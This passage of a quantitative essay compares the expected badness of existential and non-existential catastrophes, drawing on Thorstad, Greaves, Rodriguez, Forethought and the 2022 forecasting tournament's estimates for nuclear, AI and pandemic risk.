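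The same cancellation applies to expected badness. If r is 20%, an existential catastrophe this century has a badness of about 50 billion death-equivalents (this century's 10 billion lives plus a bonus of 40 billion), and 20% of that is 10 billion. If r is 1%, the badness is 1 trillion, and 1% of that is again 10 billion. Someone who doubles the estimated risk in every century therefore has to halve the badness of the catastrophe. Thorstad points out in *High Risk, Low Reward* that people who stress how high the risk is, hoping to show that reducing it is important, may have been supporting their opponents' case.

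The extra badness of a single risk depends on all the other risks. The risk in the worked example had a 0.08% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If the total risk from all causes is 20% per century, the existential part of this risk's expected badness is about 38 million. If the total is 1%, it is about 800 million, although P and q for this risk are the same in both cases.

Thorstad found that this can greatly change practical estimates. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophes by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise keep a population of 10 billion for a million years. In their most favourable case, saving a year of life cost about 13 cents. Thorstad added a 20% total risk per century and assumed that the spending would reduce biological risk only in this century. This raised the cost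 in the same case to $250, about 2,000 times as much.

This all assumes that later centuries will be about as dangerous as this one. B depends on the risk after this century, so a high risk now lowers B only to the extent that it is a sign of high risk later.

### Growing and shrinking populations

The value of a century could also change over time. If it rises in equal steps (v, 2v, 3v and so on), Thorstad's model gives a bonus of 240 billion at a constant risk of 20%. If it rises with the square of time (v, 4v, 9v and so on), the bonus is about 2.2 trillion. Growth matters far more when risk is low, because humanity is likely to reach the valuable later centuries. With squared growth and a risk of 1%, the bonus is about 2 × 10^16, or twice Bostrom's figure.

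Settling other planets could produce this kind of growth. Thorstad cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the Milky Way could support 10^25 lives per century. Even at a 20% risk, four centuries at that population would include a vast number of lives. But the calculation treats the galaxy as already full. Settling it would take tens of thousands of years even at the speed of light, and at that level of risk humanity would almost certainly go extinct long before finishing.

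The population might shrink instead. Thorstad also reports a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, below the roughly two needed for a stable population. Only 20 to 30 billion more people would then ever be born, even without a catastrophe. One objection is that high-fertility groups will make up a growing share of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that children often do not follow their parents' example.

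Nobody can confidently forecast birth rates over thousands of years, so the bonus has to reflect that uncertainty. If there is a 10% chance that the population stays at 10 billion with a risk of only 0.1% per century, that possibility alone adds about 1 trillion to B. The projection is therefore a good reason to doubt that the Earth will stay full for a billion years, but it only weakly supports setting B at 30 billion.

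### If the danger passes

The main reply to Thorstad's simple model is that the present may be unusually dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilization has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through this period, the risk could fall and stay low.

Thorstad adds this possibility to the model. Let the risk be r for N centuries, including this one, and s in every century afterwards. The bonus is then

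B = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)^(N − 1)] + (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the expected value of the dangerous centuries that remain after this one. The second is the chance of surviving them multiplied by the value of the safe period. With r at 20% and v at 10 billion, the bonus comes to:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
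|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 800 billion | 8 trillion | 80 trillion |
| 5 centuries | 430 billion | 4.1 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 10 centuries | 170 billion | 1.4 trillion | 13 trillion |
| 20 centuries | 54 billion | 180 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| 50 centuries | 40 billion | 40 billion | 42 billion |

A large bonus requires a short dangerous period and a very safe one after it. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity is so unlikely to survive it that the safe period adds almost nothing. If the danger lasts two centuries, the later risk would have to be about 1 in 1.25 million per century to get the bonus back to 10^16. At that risk, humanity would last about 125 million years on average after the dangerous period.

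Thorstad doubts that risk will fall this far. If it is high now because technology has become so destructive, more advanced technology could raise it further. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds that neither explains how greater wisdom would reduce risk by a factor of thousands. Unity is one of the virtues Ord has in mind. China and India each already contain over 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either does now. If its concern about preventing extinction grew in proportion, it would care less than seven times as much as they do.

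Thorstad thinks the best argument for a time of perils comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under certain conditions, risk first rises and then falls toward zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, while most people who think existential risk is high blame technologies such as engineered pathogens and AI. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it. The model also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, although each country would prefer others to pay.

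Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under the control of a single body able to manage the risks.

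These doubts are reasons to think a time of perils unlikely, but even an unlikely possibility can dominate the average bonus. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk after this century stays at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million. The correct method is to calculate the bonus in each case and then average, which gives 100 trillion. Putting the average risk of 19.8% into the simple formula would give only about 40 billion. To keep the bonus small, Thorstad would need to show that a very safe future is extremely improbable, and his arguments are not strong enough to show that.

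### Between the extremes

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, generalizes the model so that risk and value can vary in any way over time. The generalized model uses years instead of centuries. It multiplies the value of each year by the chance of surviving to the end of that year, then adds the products.

In his main example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for 100 years, which adds up to 20% over the century, and 0.01% a year after that. The universe ends after 10,000 years. The expected value of the future is 5,117 years of a world like today's, and halving the risk for the next five years raises it by 28.6 years, to 5,145. The 5,117 years include the first century and account for the 20% chance that humanity doesn't survive it. If humanity does survive, the remaining 9,900 years are worth about 6,280 years of today's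 world. At 10 billion lives per century, the bonus is about 630 billion lives. This is nearly 16 times the bonus under a constant 20% risk, but about a sixteen-thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

Muñoz Morán also compares 20 combinations of risk and value. The following table covers 12 of them. It gives the value of reducing risk by a hundredth of 1% of its level for five years, measured in years of today's world:

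| Risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Fast growth up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradually decreasing | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |

Cubic growth is a rough model of space settlement, because the volume of an expanding sphere grows with the cube of time. After a single dangerous period, cubic growth makes risk reduction about 6 million times as valuable as it is with constant value. Adding a second dangerous period lowers the results by less than a fifth. Fast but limited growth is worth more than cubic growth when risk stays high, because it comes sooner, but cubic growth eventually overtakes it when humanity is likely to survive for a long time. The exact numbers depend on the model's default settings, which are not measurements.

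Muñoz Morán proves that these results remain finite for all the paths of value he considers, as long as the risk does not fall toward zero. If risk fell toward zero fast enough, humanity would have some chance of lasting forever, and the bonus could be infinite in a universe without an end.

### Discounting and upper limits

A discount rate gives future lives less weight the later they occur. It shrinks the bonus as continuing risk does, by reducing the weight of each successive century by a constant proportion. At 1% a year, a life a century from now counts for 37% of a life today. Even if humanity were certain to survive forever with 10 billion lives per century, B would be only 5.9 billion, which is too small to support Parfit's ranking of the two wars. With an extinction risk of 20% per century, B would be 4.2 billion. With no extinction risk and a discount rate of 0.1% a year, it would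 be 95 billion.

Whether such a rate is justified depends on the reason for it. If the reason is that future people might never exist, r already covers this, and discounting again would count it twice. If the reason is that future people will be richer, the rate applies to money, because an extra dollar means less to a richer person, but not to the value of their lives. The remaining reason is a pure preference for the present. At 1% a year, this preference makes one life today worth about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. Kent rejects it because he sees no good reason to prefer a stranger alive today to a stranger in the future.

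Another way to limit the bonus is to put a ceiling on total value, so that each additional life adds less than the one before. For example, the value of n future lives could be M × (1 − e^(−n/M)), where M is the ceiling. This value is close to n when n is much smaller than M, and it never exceeds M. With a ceiling of 1 trillion, Bostrom's figures of 10^16 and 10^52 lives are both worth 1 trillion. The bonus under a constant 20% risk falls only from 40 billion to 38 billion.

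A ceiling prevents a tiny chance of an enormous future from outweighing everything else, but there is no obvious way to decide how high it should be. It also has an uncomfortable implication. Once the total is close to the ceiling, another billion happy lives would be worth almost nothing, even though each of those people would value their life as much as anyone else. (The growth limit in Muñoz Morán's table is different, because it applies to the value of each year, and the total can keep rising for as long as humanity lasts.)

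### Theories that do not add up welfare

Some theories of value don't add up separate lives. Average utilitarianism, for instance, judges a world by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, compare it with the total view using 10 billion people who each have a welfare of 1. The choice is between raising everyone's welfare to 2 and creating new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better if there are enough of them. On the average view it is always worse, because it keeps the average below 1.5, while raising everyone's welfare brings the average to 2.

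This seems to make the bonus small. B would be zero if future people were exactly as well off as the average person so far, because their existence would leave the average unchanged. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the result changes once we include everyone whose welfare our choices do not affect. This "background population" includes past people, animals, and possibly distant aliens. Earth has trillions of vertebrates at any one time.

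Suppose a background population of 10^15 creatures has an average welfare of zero. Raising the welfare of 10 billion present people from 1 to 2 increases the overall average by about 0.00001. Creating a trillion people with a welfare of 1.5 increases it by about 0.0015, or 150 times as much. The total view gives the same ratio. In general, adding n people with welfare u to a much larger background population with average welfare w changes the average almost in proportion to n × (u − w). Each new person has nearly the same effect as the last, so a very large future can matter a great deal on the average view too.

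Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a critical-level theory. Such a theory adds up the values of lives, but a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level, in this case the average welfare of the background population. If future people have twice that welfare, each life counts for half as much as on the total view, and the bonus is half as large. If animals and past people were on average better off than future people will be, the bonus is negative. The size of B on the average view therefore depends heavily on how good the lives of wild animals are, which nobody knows with much confidence.

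### Assumptions and the bonuses they imply

The figures below are in death-equivalents. Unless otherwise noted in a row, they assume 10 billion lives per century, no discounting and constant value across centuries.

| Assumptions | Bonus (B) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion people for a billion years, no later catastrophe (Bostrom) | 10,000 trillion |
| 10 billion people for a billion years, no later catastrophe (Kent) | 100,000 trillion |
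| Constant risk of 20% per century | 40 billion |
| Constant risk of 1% per century | 990 billion |
| Constant risk of 0.1% per century | 10 trillion |
| Constant risk of 20%, value growing in equal steps | 240 billion |
| Constant risk of 20%, value growing with the square of time | 2.2 trillion |
| Fertility permanently at 1.66 births per woman, no catastrophe | 20–30 billion |
| Risk of 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% per century | 80 trillion |
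| Risk of 20% for 50 centuries, then 0.01% per century | 42 billion |
| Risk of 20% this century, then about 1% per century for 9,900 years (Muñoz Morán) | about 630 billion |
| 1% chance that later risk is one in a million per century, otherwise 20% | 100 trillion |
| No extinction risk, discount rate of 1% a year | 5.9 billion |
| Bostrom's 10^16 lives, with a ceiling of 1 trillion on total value | 1 trillion |
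| Average utilitarianism, future people as well off as the average so far | 0 |
| Average utilitarianism, constant risk of 20%, very large background population with half the welfare of future people | 20 billion |

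## Where the line between existential and other catastrophes falls

If civilization recovers from a catastrophe that kills 1 billion people, the formula gives it a badness of 1 billion. If the same catastrophe counts as existential and the bonus is 100 billion, its badness is 101 billion. The classification can therefore matter far more than the death toll, but people draw the line in different places. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, uses "existential risk" interchangeably with extinction risk. Toby Ord's typology is broader. One of its three main types of existential catastrophe is a collapse from which civilization cannot recover, according to EA Forum's *civilizational collapse*.

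### From extinction to expected value

Greaves compares several candidate definitions of existential catastrophe, starting with the extinction of the human species. If humans evolved into a different species that lived equally well, *Homo sapiens* would be gone but nothing terrible would have happened. It also wouldn't be terrible if humans abandoned Earth and flourished elsewhere. A better definition is therefore the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

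Greaves thinks even this is too narrow. A nuclear war could leave a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilization ever emerging again. A totalitarian regime could use technology to keep permanent control of the world, or extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Humanity would survive all of these but could lose most of its future's value.

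Most writers on the subject, including Bostrom and Ord, define existential catastrophe to include the loss of humanity's potential, but "potential" can mean several things. If it means the value of the best future that is still possible, it hardly ever falls. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best future is still possible, so on this reading no existential catastrophe has occurred. Ord also considers defining potential as the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves objects that people worry about permanent dictatorships because they don't expect humanity to follow that policy.

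The dictatorship looks very different if we weight each future by its probability. Suppose the future was worth 100 before the takeover and would be worth 5 under permanent dictatorship. With a 1% chance of escaping and regaining the full 100, the expected value is 5.95, so the takeover has destroyed about 94% of the future's original value. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that using expected value directly is less confusing.

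The definition could instead refer to the value that an event actually destroys. Greaves's example against this is someone who helps a stranger cross the road. The small delay changes which people are born later, which leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century afterwards. Helping the stranger would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange, although it wouldn't give anyone a reason to stop helping strangers, because refusing could just as easily have led to disaster. A definition based on expected value avoids the problem, since no one had evidence at the time that helping the stranger made a takeover more likely.

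A definition based on expected value still has to distinguish events that cause a loss of value from events that only reveal one. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world and secretly makes its rule permanent. People hope to overthrow it until they discover the truth. Their estimate of the future's value then drops, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Greaves therefore asks what would follow if the event occurred, holding fixed whatever it does not cause. Philosophers call this "counterfactual imaging". The discovery is not itself a catastrophe, because it does not affect how long the dictatorship lasts.

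Greaves prefers to call an event an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value, where 100% is the loss that immediate, painless extinction would cause. Greaves suggests 90% as a "large" fraction but considers 50% reasonable too.

### Catastrophes that destroy part of the future

Any threshold creates a problem for the formula. If the threshold is 50%, a catastrophe that destroys 49% of the future's expected value gets no bonus and one that destroys 51% gets all of it. A simple solution is to give each outcome a share of the bonus equal to the share of the future that it destroys. Let c be the average share lost in a catastrophe that does not destroy the whole future. The formula becomes:

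expected badness = P × [(1 − q) × (D + c × B) + q × (X + B)]

Here q covers only outcomes in which the whole future is lost, such as extinction. A value of 5% for c could mean that civilization has a 5% chance of never recovering, or that it does recover but its future is 5% worse.

In the worked example with a bonus of 100 billion, the non-existential part was 39.2 million and the existential part was 86.4 million. If c is 5%, the non-existential part rises to 235.2 million, or 73% of the new total. Because catastrophes with survivors are 49 times as likely as extinction, they account for half of the expected loss to the future when c is only about 2%, whatever the size of the bonus.

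In *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (GiveWell, 2015), Nick Beckstead explained how the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization, was approaching these risks. He distinguished "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "level 2" events, which kill everyone. One school of thought holds that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, so anyone concerned about the long-term future should focus almost entirely on extinction. Beckstead associated this view with two research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He favoured a "dual focus" on both kinds of event.

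He accepted, for the sake of argument, that the long-term future matters overwhelmingly. But he believed that for almost every risk, except possibly advanced AI, events killing hundreds of millions were far more likely than extinction. Although he thought recovery from such an event was much more likely than not, even a modest chance of permanent damage could make these events together roughly as large a threat to the future as extinction.

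The main reason for this is that little is known about how the world would recover from such an event. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population, but it struck before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it does not show that such progress would survive a similar shock. The 1918 influenza pandemic and the two world wars came later, but each killed about 5% or less. Historians also disagree about why the progress occurred. David Christian told Beckstead that some very general features of industrialization, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between generations. Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe. If Mokyr is right, a catastrophe that destroyed today's leading scientific institutions could do lasting damage even if billions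 of people survived.

A catastrophe could also improve the future, which would make c smaller or negative. One commenter pointed out that the Black Death raised wages and weakened feudalism in Western Europe. Others have suggested that a catastrophe might act as a warning, or delay dangerous technologies until societies were more mature. Beckstead doubted that these benefits would outweigh the harm. He thought warnings are usually specific to one danger, since people cite the 1918 pandemic to support biosecurity but much less when they discuss nuclear weapons. He acknowledged that his overall judgment would be hard to justify formally.

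Carl Shulman, another commenter, agreed that the two kinds of event could threaten the future to a similar degree, but noted that this concerns their total importance, not what additional effort would achieve. If institutions neglect the most extreme scenarios, preventing them might still be the better opportunity. Beckstead replied that, for most risks, both levels of severity seemed about equally neglected.

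### Whether survivors would rebuild

The value of c depends partly on whether the survivors would die out. Luisa Rodriguez investigated this in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020). She considered three catastrophes and judged the chance of extinction within about a generation:

- If 50% of people died and infrastructure remained intact, extinction would be "exceedingly unlikely".
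- If 90% died, with major damage to infrastructure and a nuclear winter, it would be "very unlikely".
- If 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people in similar or worse conditions, it would be "fairly unlikely".

She thought extinction would become more likely than not once the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Parfit's first war, which kills 99% of people, leaves 80 million. If she is right, those survivors would probably not die out, and how bad the war is in the long term would depend mainly on what they rebuild.

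Rodriguez's reasons are partly historical, since humans lived without modern technology for hundreds of thousands of years in many climates. Leftover food and supplies would also give survivors time to learn. But groups of European explorers, such as the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, starved in places where local people lived well, evidently because even fit, well-equipped adults could not learn to feed themselves quickly enough. Rodriguez replies that probably 1 to 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, and many of them already have the skills they would need.

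Survivors would also be scattered, and humanity continues if even a few groups succeed. To illustrate this, Rodriguez imagined 8 million survivors in separate groups, each with a 99% chance of dying out:

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

She finds it implausible that a group of 100,000 people, let alone a million, would have so little chance. She points out that the calculation assumes the groups' fates are independent. If there is a 10% chance of a shock that would kill every group, such as an extremely long winter, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. Her cases are therefore most persuasive for catastrophes that affect regions unequally and whose effects soon fade.

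Humanity could survive a collapse but never recover from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a permanent loss of capacity as existential when it destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential. It separates the length of a collapse from whether civilization can recover, because a collapse could last for centuries and still be temporary. The time needed to recover depends on how much is lost and what counts as recovery, as *How long until recovery after collapse?* notes. Restoring farming villages is much easier than restoring a global industrial civilization.

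In a second study, Rodriguez put the chance of regaining technological civilization between 97% and 99.99%. She estimated recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions, even if people had returned to hunting and gathering. Agriculture arose independently in several places once the climate stabilized after the last ice age, so she expects people would develop it again. Industrialization is less certain because it has happened only once, although the Roman Empire and Song dynasty China may have come close. Survivors would have fewer easy-to-reach natural resources, but they would have books, machines and scrap metal to learn from and reuse.

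These probabilities are probably too optimistic. They come from comparing the recovery time with the risk of natural extinction, which Rodriguez put at 1 in 870,000 a year. Over 3,700 years, that risk adds up to only 0.4%. If the risk from all causes, including leftover weapons, were 1 in 10,000 a year, it would add up to 31%. The method also assumes that people would industrialize again if they survived long enough. In a more pessimistic calculation, Rodriguez supposed that Britain's Industrial Revolution had only a 10% chance of happening as early as it did. A repeat would then take 90,000 years on average, and the chance that natural extinction would come first would be about 9%.

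Rodriguez wrote this study in 2019 and 2020 but posted it more than two years later as an unfinished draft, warning that parts were likely to be substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely. Her biggest concern was extreme climate change, which could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

Recovery might not be permanent either. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulated civilizations over 1,000 years. When societies regained 15% or less of their resource base after a collapse, they soon exhausted it and collapsed again, for three cycles in total. Faster depletion produced up to eight cycles, while slow depletion and high recovery prevented collapse. The number of cycles depends on the chosen settings, so the simulations do not show how often real civilizations would collapse.

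A rebuilt civilization would also have to face dangerous technologies again. Suppose humanity is halfway through a dangerous period and has an 80% chance of surviving the second half. If a collapse sends it back to the start and each half is equally dangerous, its chance of surviving the whole period falls to 64%. The collapse would then reduce the future's expected value by one-fifth, even if recovery were certain.

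The new civilization could also have worse values or institutions. Beckstead worried that a catastrophe might weaken open societies relative to authoritarian ones, or lead to a less tolerant global culture that became entrenched. People in such a world might also handle powerful technologies less carefully. There are no good estimates of how likely any of this is. In the worked example, catastrophes with survivors account for most of the expected loss to the future if c exceeds just 2%, so there is a good case for including c in the formula even when its value is a guess.

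### Maximizing the chance of an acceptable future

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule treats all OK outcomes alike, so it ignores trajectory changes, which are lasting changes to the value of a future without an existential catastrophe.

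Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this rule. The paper compares an action x with a baseline b, in which the time or money available is simply wasted. P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, and a future after an existential catastrophe is worth zero. The value of the action relative to the baseline is PxKx − PbKb, which can be split into two parts:

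(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The part before the plus sign is the value of making survival with good prospects more likely. The part after it is the value of changing how good that future would be. (This P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, unlike the catastrophe probability in the main formula.)

In the paper's main example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently make the future 5% less valuable by restricting freedom and reducing diversity. If the future is otherwise worth 100, then Pb is 99%, Kb is 100, Px is 100% and Kx is 95. Preventing extinction adds 1 and the worse future subtracts 5, a net loss of 4, or about 4% of the original expected value. Under maxipok, the world government is still the better choice because only the gain of 1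 counts.

The calculation leaves out people alive today. With 8 billion people included and a bonus of 100 billion, eliminating a 1% extinction risk prevents an expected loss of 1.08 billion death-equivalents, while losing 5% of the future is as bad as 5 billion deaths. At that level of risk, the world government would do more good than harm only if the bonus were below 2 billion. With a bonus of 100 billion, the extinction risk would have to be above about 4.6%. The example therefore does not show that trajectory changes usually matter more than survival.

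Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad. He defended this picture by saying that extinction is close to all-or-nothing and that many sufficiently good civilizations might gradually approach the best possible path. A civilization that started out 5% worse would then end up almost as good as the others, and the loss in the world government example would disappear.

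Forethought doubts that civilizations would converge in this way. An immortal dictator could learn what is morally best and not care, or deliberately avoid arguments that might change their mind. Some selfish desires, such as the desire to be richer than everyone else, have no obvious limit, which weakens the hope that very rich people would run out of worthwhile ways to spend money on themselves and turn to doing good. People could also devote their wealth to mistaken moral goals, such as building endless temples to their god.

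There are two other ways to defend Bostrom's picture. One is that value has a low ceiling, so most surviving civilizations might get close to it. Forethought replies that the ceiling would have to be low enough to reach easily but high enough that the world is not already near it. The other is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, which would make every other future almost worthless by comparison. Some people report experiences far more intense than any others in their lives, but perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow much more slowly than their physical causes, and pleasure may behave similarly. Forethought is undecided on this point.

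Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest, the future could be neither very good nor nearly worthless, because different groups could control different parts of space. Suppose half of all resources go to the best use and the other half produce almost nothing. The future is then worth about half of what it could be. If the best possible future is worth 100 and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, increasing the well-used share by one percentage point adds 0.9 to expected value, while increasing the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.5. The future could also have intermediate value if many civilizations converge on the best path but some groups do not.

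The case against maxipok still requires trajectory changes to last. If the harm from the world government ended after one-tenth of the future's value had passed, the loss would be 0.5 instead of 5, and preventing extinction would be worth more. Forethought argues that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that groups settling distant star systems could defend them against much stronger attackers. It considers such a lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. The strength of the argument depends heavily on these claims, which are speculative and involve technologies that do not exist yet.

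Forethought proposes focusing not on existential catastrophe but on "grand challenges", which are events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. That threshold is far lower than the 50% or 90% Greaves suggests for an existential catastrophe.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

A future full of suffering could be worse than no future at all. On Greaves's scale, where extinction is a loss of 100%, such a future would be a loss of more than 100%. If a takeover kills nobody but replaces an expected future worth 100 billion death-equivalents with one worth minus 300 billion, the loss is 400 billion, or four times the bonus. With no deaths to add, that is also the takeover's total badness, compared with 108 billion for extinction. The takeover would then deserve as much attention as extinction even if it were about a quarter as likely.

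Maxipok treats all existential catastrophes alike, so it cannot make this distinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, and a policy would cut this to 7% but add a 2% chance of the future worth minus 300 billion. The chance of an existential catastrophe falls from 10% to 9%, so following maxipok means adopting the policy. But the extra percentage point of good futures adds only 1 billion to expected value, while the chance of the terrible future subtracts 6 billion.

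The split used by Forethought has the same limitation if it assigns zero to every existential catastrophe. With C as the expected value of the future after such a catastrophe, the full expression is:

(Px − Pb)(Kb − Cb) + Px(Kx − Kb) + (1 − Px)(Cx − Cb)

The last term is the value of making existential catastrophes less bad when they happen. It is zero if every such catastrophe means extinction, but it could be the largest term for an action that makes permanent mass suffering less likely.

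Greaves's permanence requirement excludes one kind of terrible outcome. In an unrealistic example, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, and the world then returns to normal. The total loss could be as great as that of extinction, but the rest of the future would be unaffected. Leaving such cases out of the definition keeps attention on more realistic dangers, but the formula should still count the suffering in full as part of the badness of a non-existential catastrophe.

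Badness may also have no limit. Many people feel that a wonderful society ten times as large would not be ten times as good, but Forethought thinks it at least fairly plausible that a world of extreme suffering ten times as large would be ten times as bad. If both views are right, value has an upper limit but no lower limit. Roughly 10^22 star systems are within reach, and using all of them to cause suffering could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best possible future is good. Even a tiny chance of such an outcome would then make the bonus negative, which would favour extinction over survival. Forethought treats this as a reason to doubt that an upper limit on value can support maxipok.

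## Forecasts that separate catastrophe from extinction

Applying the formula to real risks requires estimates of both P and q. Many published estimates give only P × q, the probability of an existential catastrophe, and don't show how likely a catastrophe with survivors is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants gave separate estimates, for each cause, of the chance of a catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) and the chance of extinction.

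### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. According to Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks with the institute, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier contests. The other 80 were experts on particular risks or on existential risk in general.

There were four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They later joined teams, discussed the questions and wrote a shared document combining their arguments for the team's median forecast and for higher and lower ones. They could revise their forecasts along the way, and the institute reported each group's median from the final stage.

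Accuracy was difficult to reward, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and a forecaster who correctly predicts survival has to wait until 2100. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

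For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those whose predictions came closest scored highest. Someone who believed that AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction, but expected the median superforecaster to say 0.4%, could give both answers honestly and still score well. The method rewards people for understanding how others think about a question, so if the whole group makes the same mistake, it rewards them for predicting that mistake. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

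The tournament's funders worried that discussing how a virus could kill billions of people might spread dangerous information, so participants answered the pathogen questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without explaining their forecasts. The pathogen figures below come from the second survey.

Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, lists the medians for each cause. The last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe, which gives a rough value of q:

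| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Rough q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
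| All causes | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

Participants also forecast global warming and the growth of clean energy, but the results don't include a pair of catastrophe and extinction forecasts for climate change, the fourth risk in the 2021 post.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. These values of q cover only extinction, so q would be higher if it covered every existential catastrophe.

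### Why a ratio of medians is only a guide

The person with the median forecast for catastrophe may not be the person with the median forecast for extinction. Suppose three people make these invented forecasts:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Second | 4% | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| Third | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Median | 4% | 0.1% | 1% |

The ratio of the medians is 0.1% divided by 4%, or 2.5%. None of the three forecasters has a q of 2.5%, and the median of their values is 1%. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes the same problem with multiplying medians. Multiplying a survey group's median chance that someone develops superintelligence by its median chance that superintelligence would then cause extinction can give a result far from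 the group's median forecast of extinction from superintelligence.

The median may also be the wrong summary for expected badness. Someone who trusts the three forecasters equally should use their average probability of extinction, 0.2%, which is twice the median. One very worried forecaster can raise the average a lot without changing the median.

In the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk from separate causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median estimate for extinction from all causes was 1%. Some of the gap could come from causes that the tournament didn't ask about. It could also arise because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, or because people give higher answers to broader questions. Differences of a factor of two between risks should therefore carry little weight.

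### Testing the ranking

Setting X at 8 billion leaves only D and B to choose. If a non-existential catastrophe kills 1 billion people on average and there is no bonus, the expected badness is 45 million deaths for nuclear war and 48 million for AI. The AI total is slightly higher, although an AI catastrophe is only about half as likely, because extinction contributes 30 million deaths for AI and only 6 million for nuclear war.

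But 1 billion is close to the lowest possible value of D, since a catastrophe has to kill at least 800 million people to count. Nuclear war takes the lead once D exceeds about 1.1 billion. At 2 billion, which is well within the range that the power laws for pandemics suggested, the results are:

| Cause | B = 0 | B = 100 billion | B = 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 84 million | 158 million | 7.5 billion |
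| AI | 65 million | 445 million | 38 billion |
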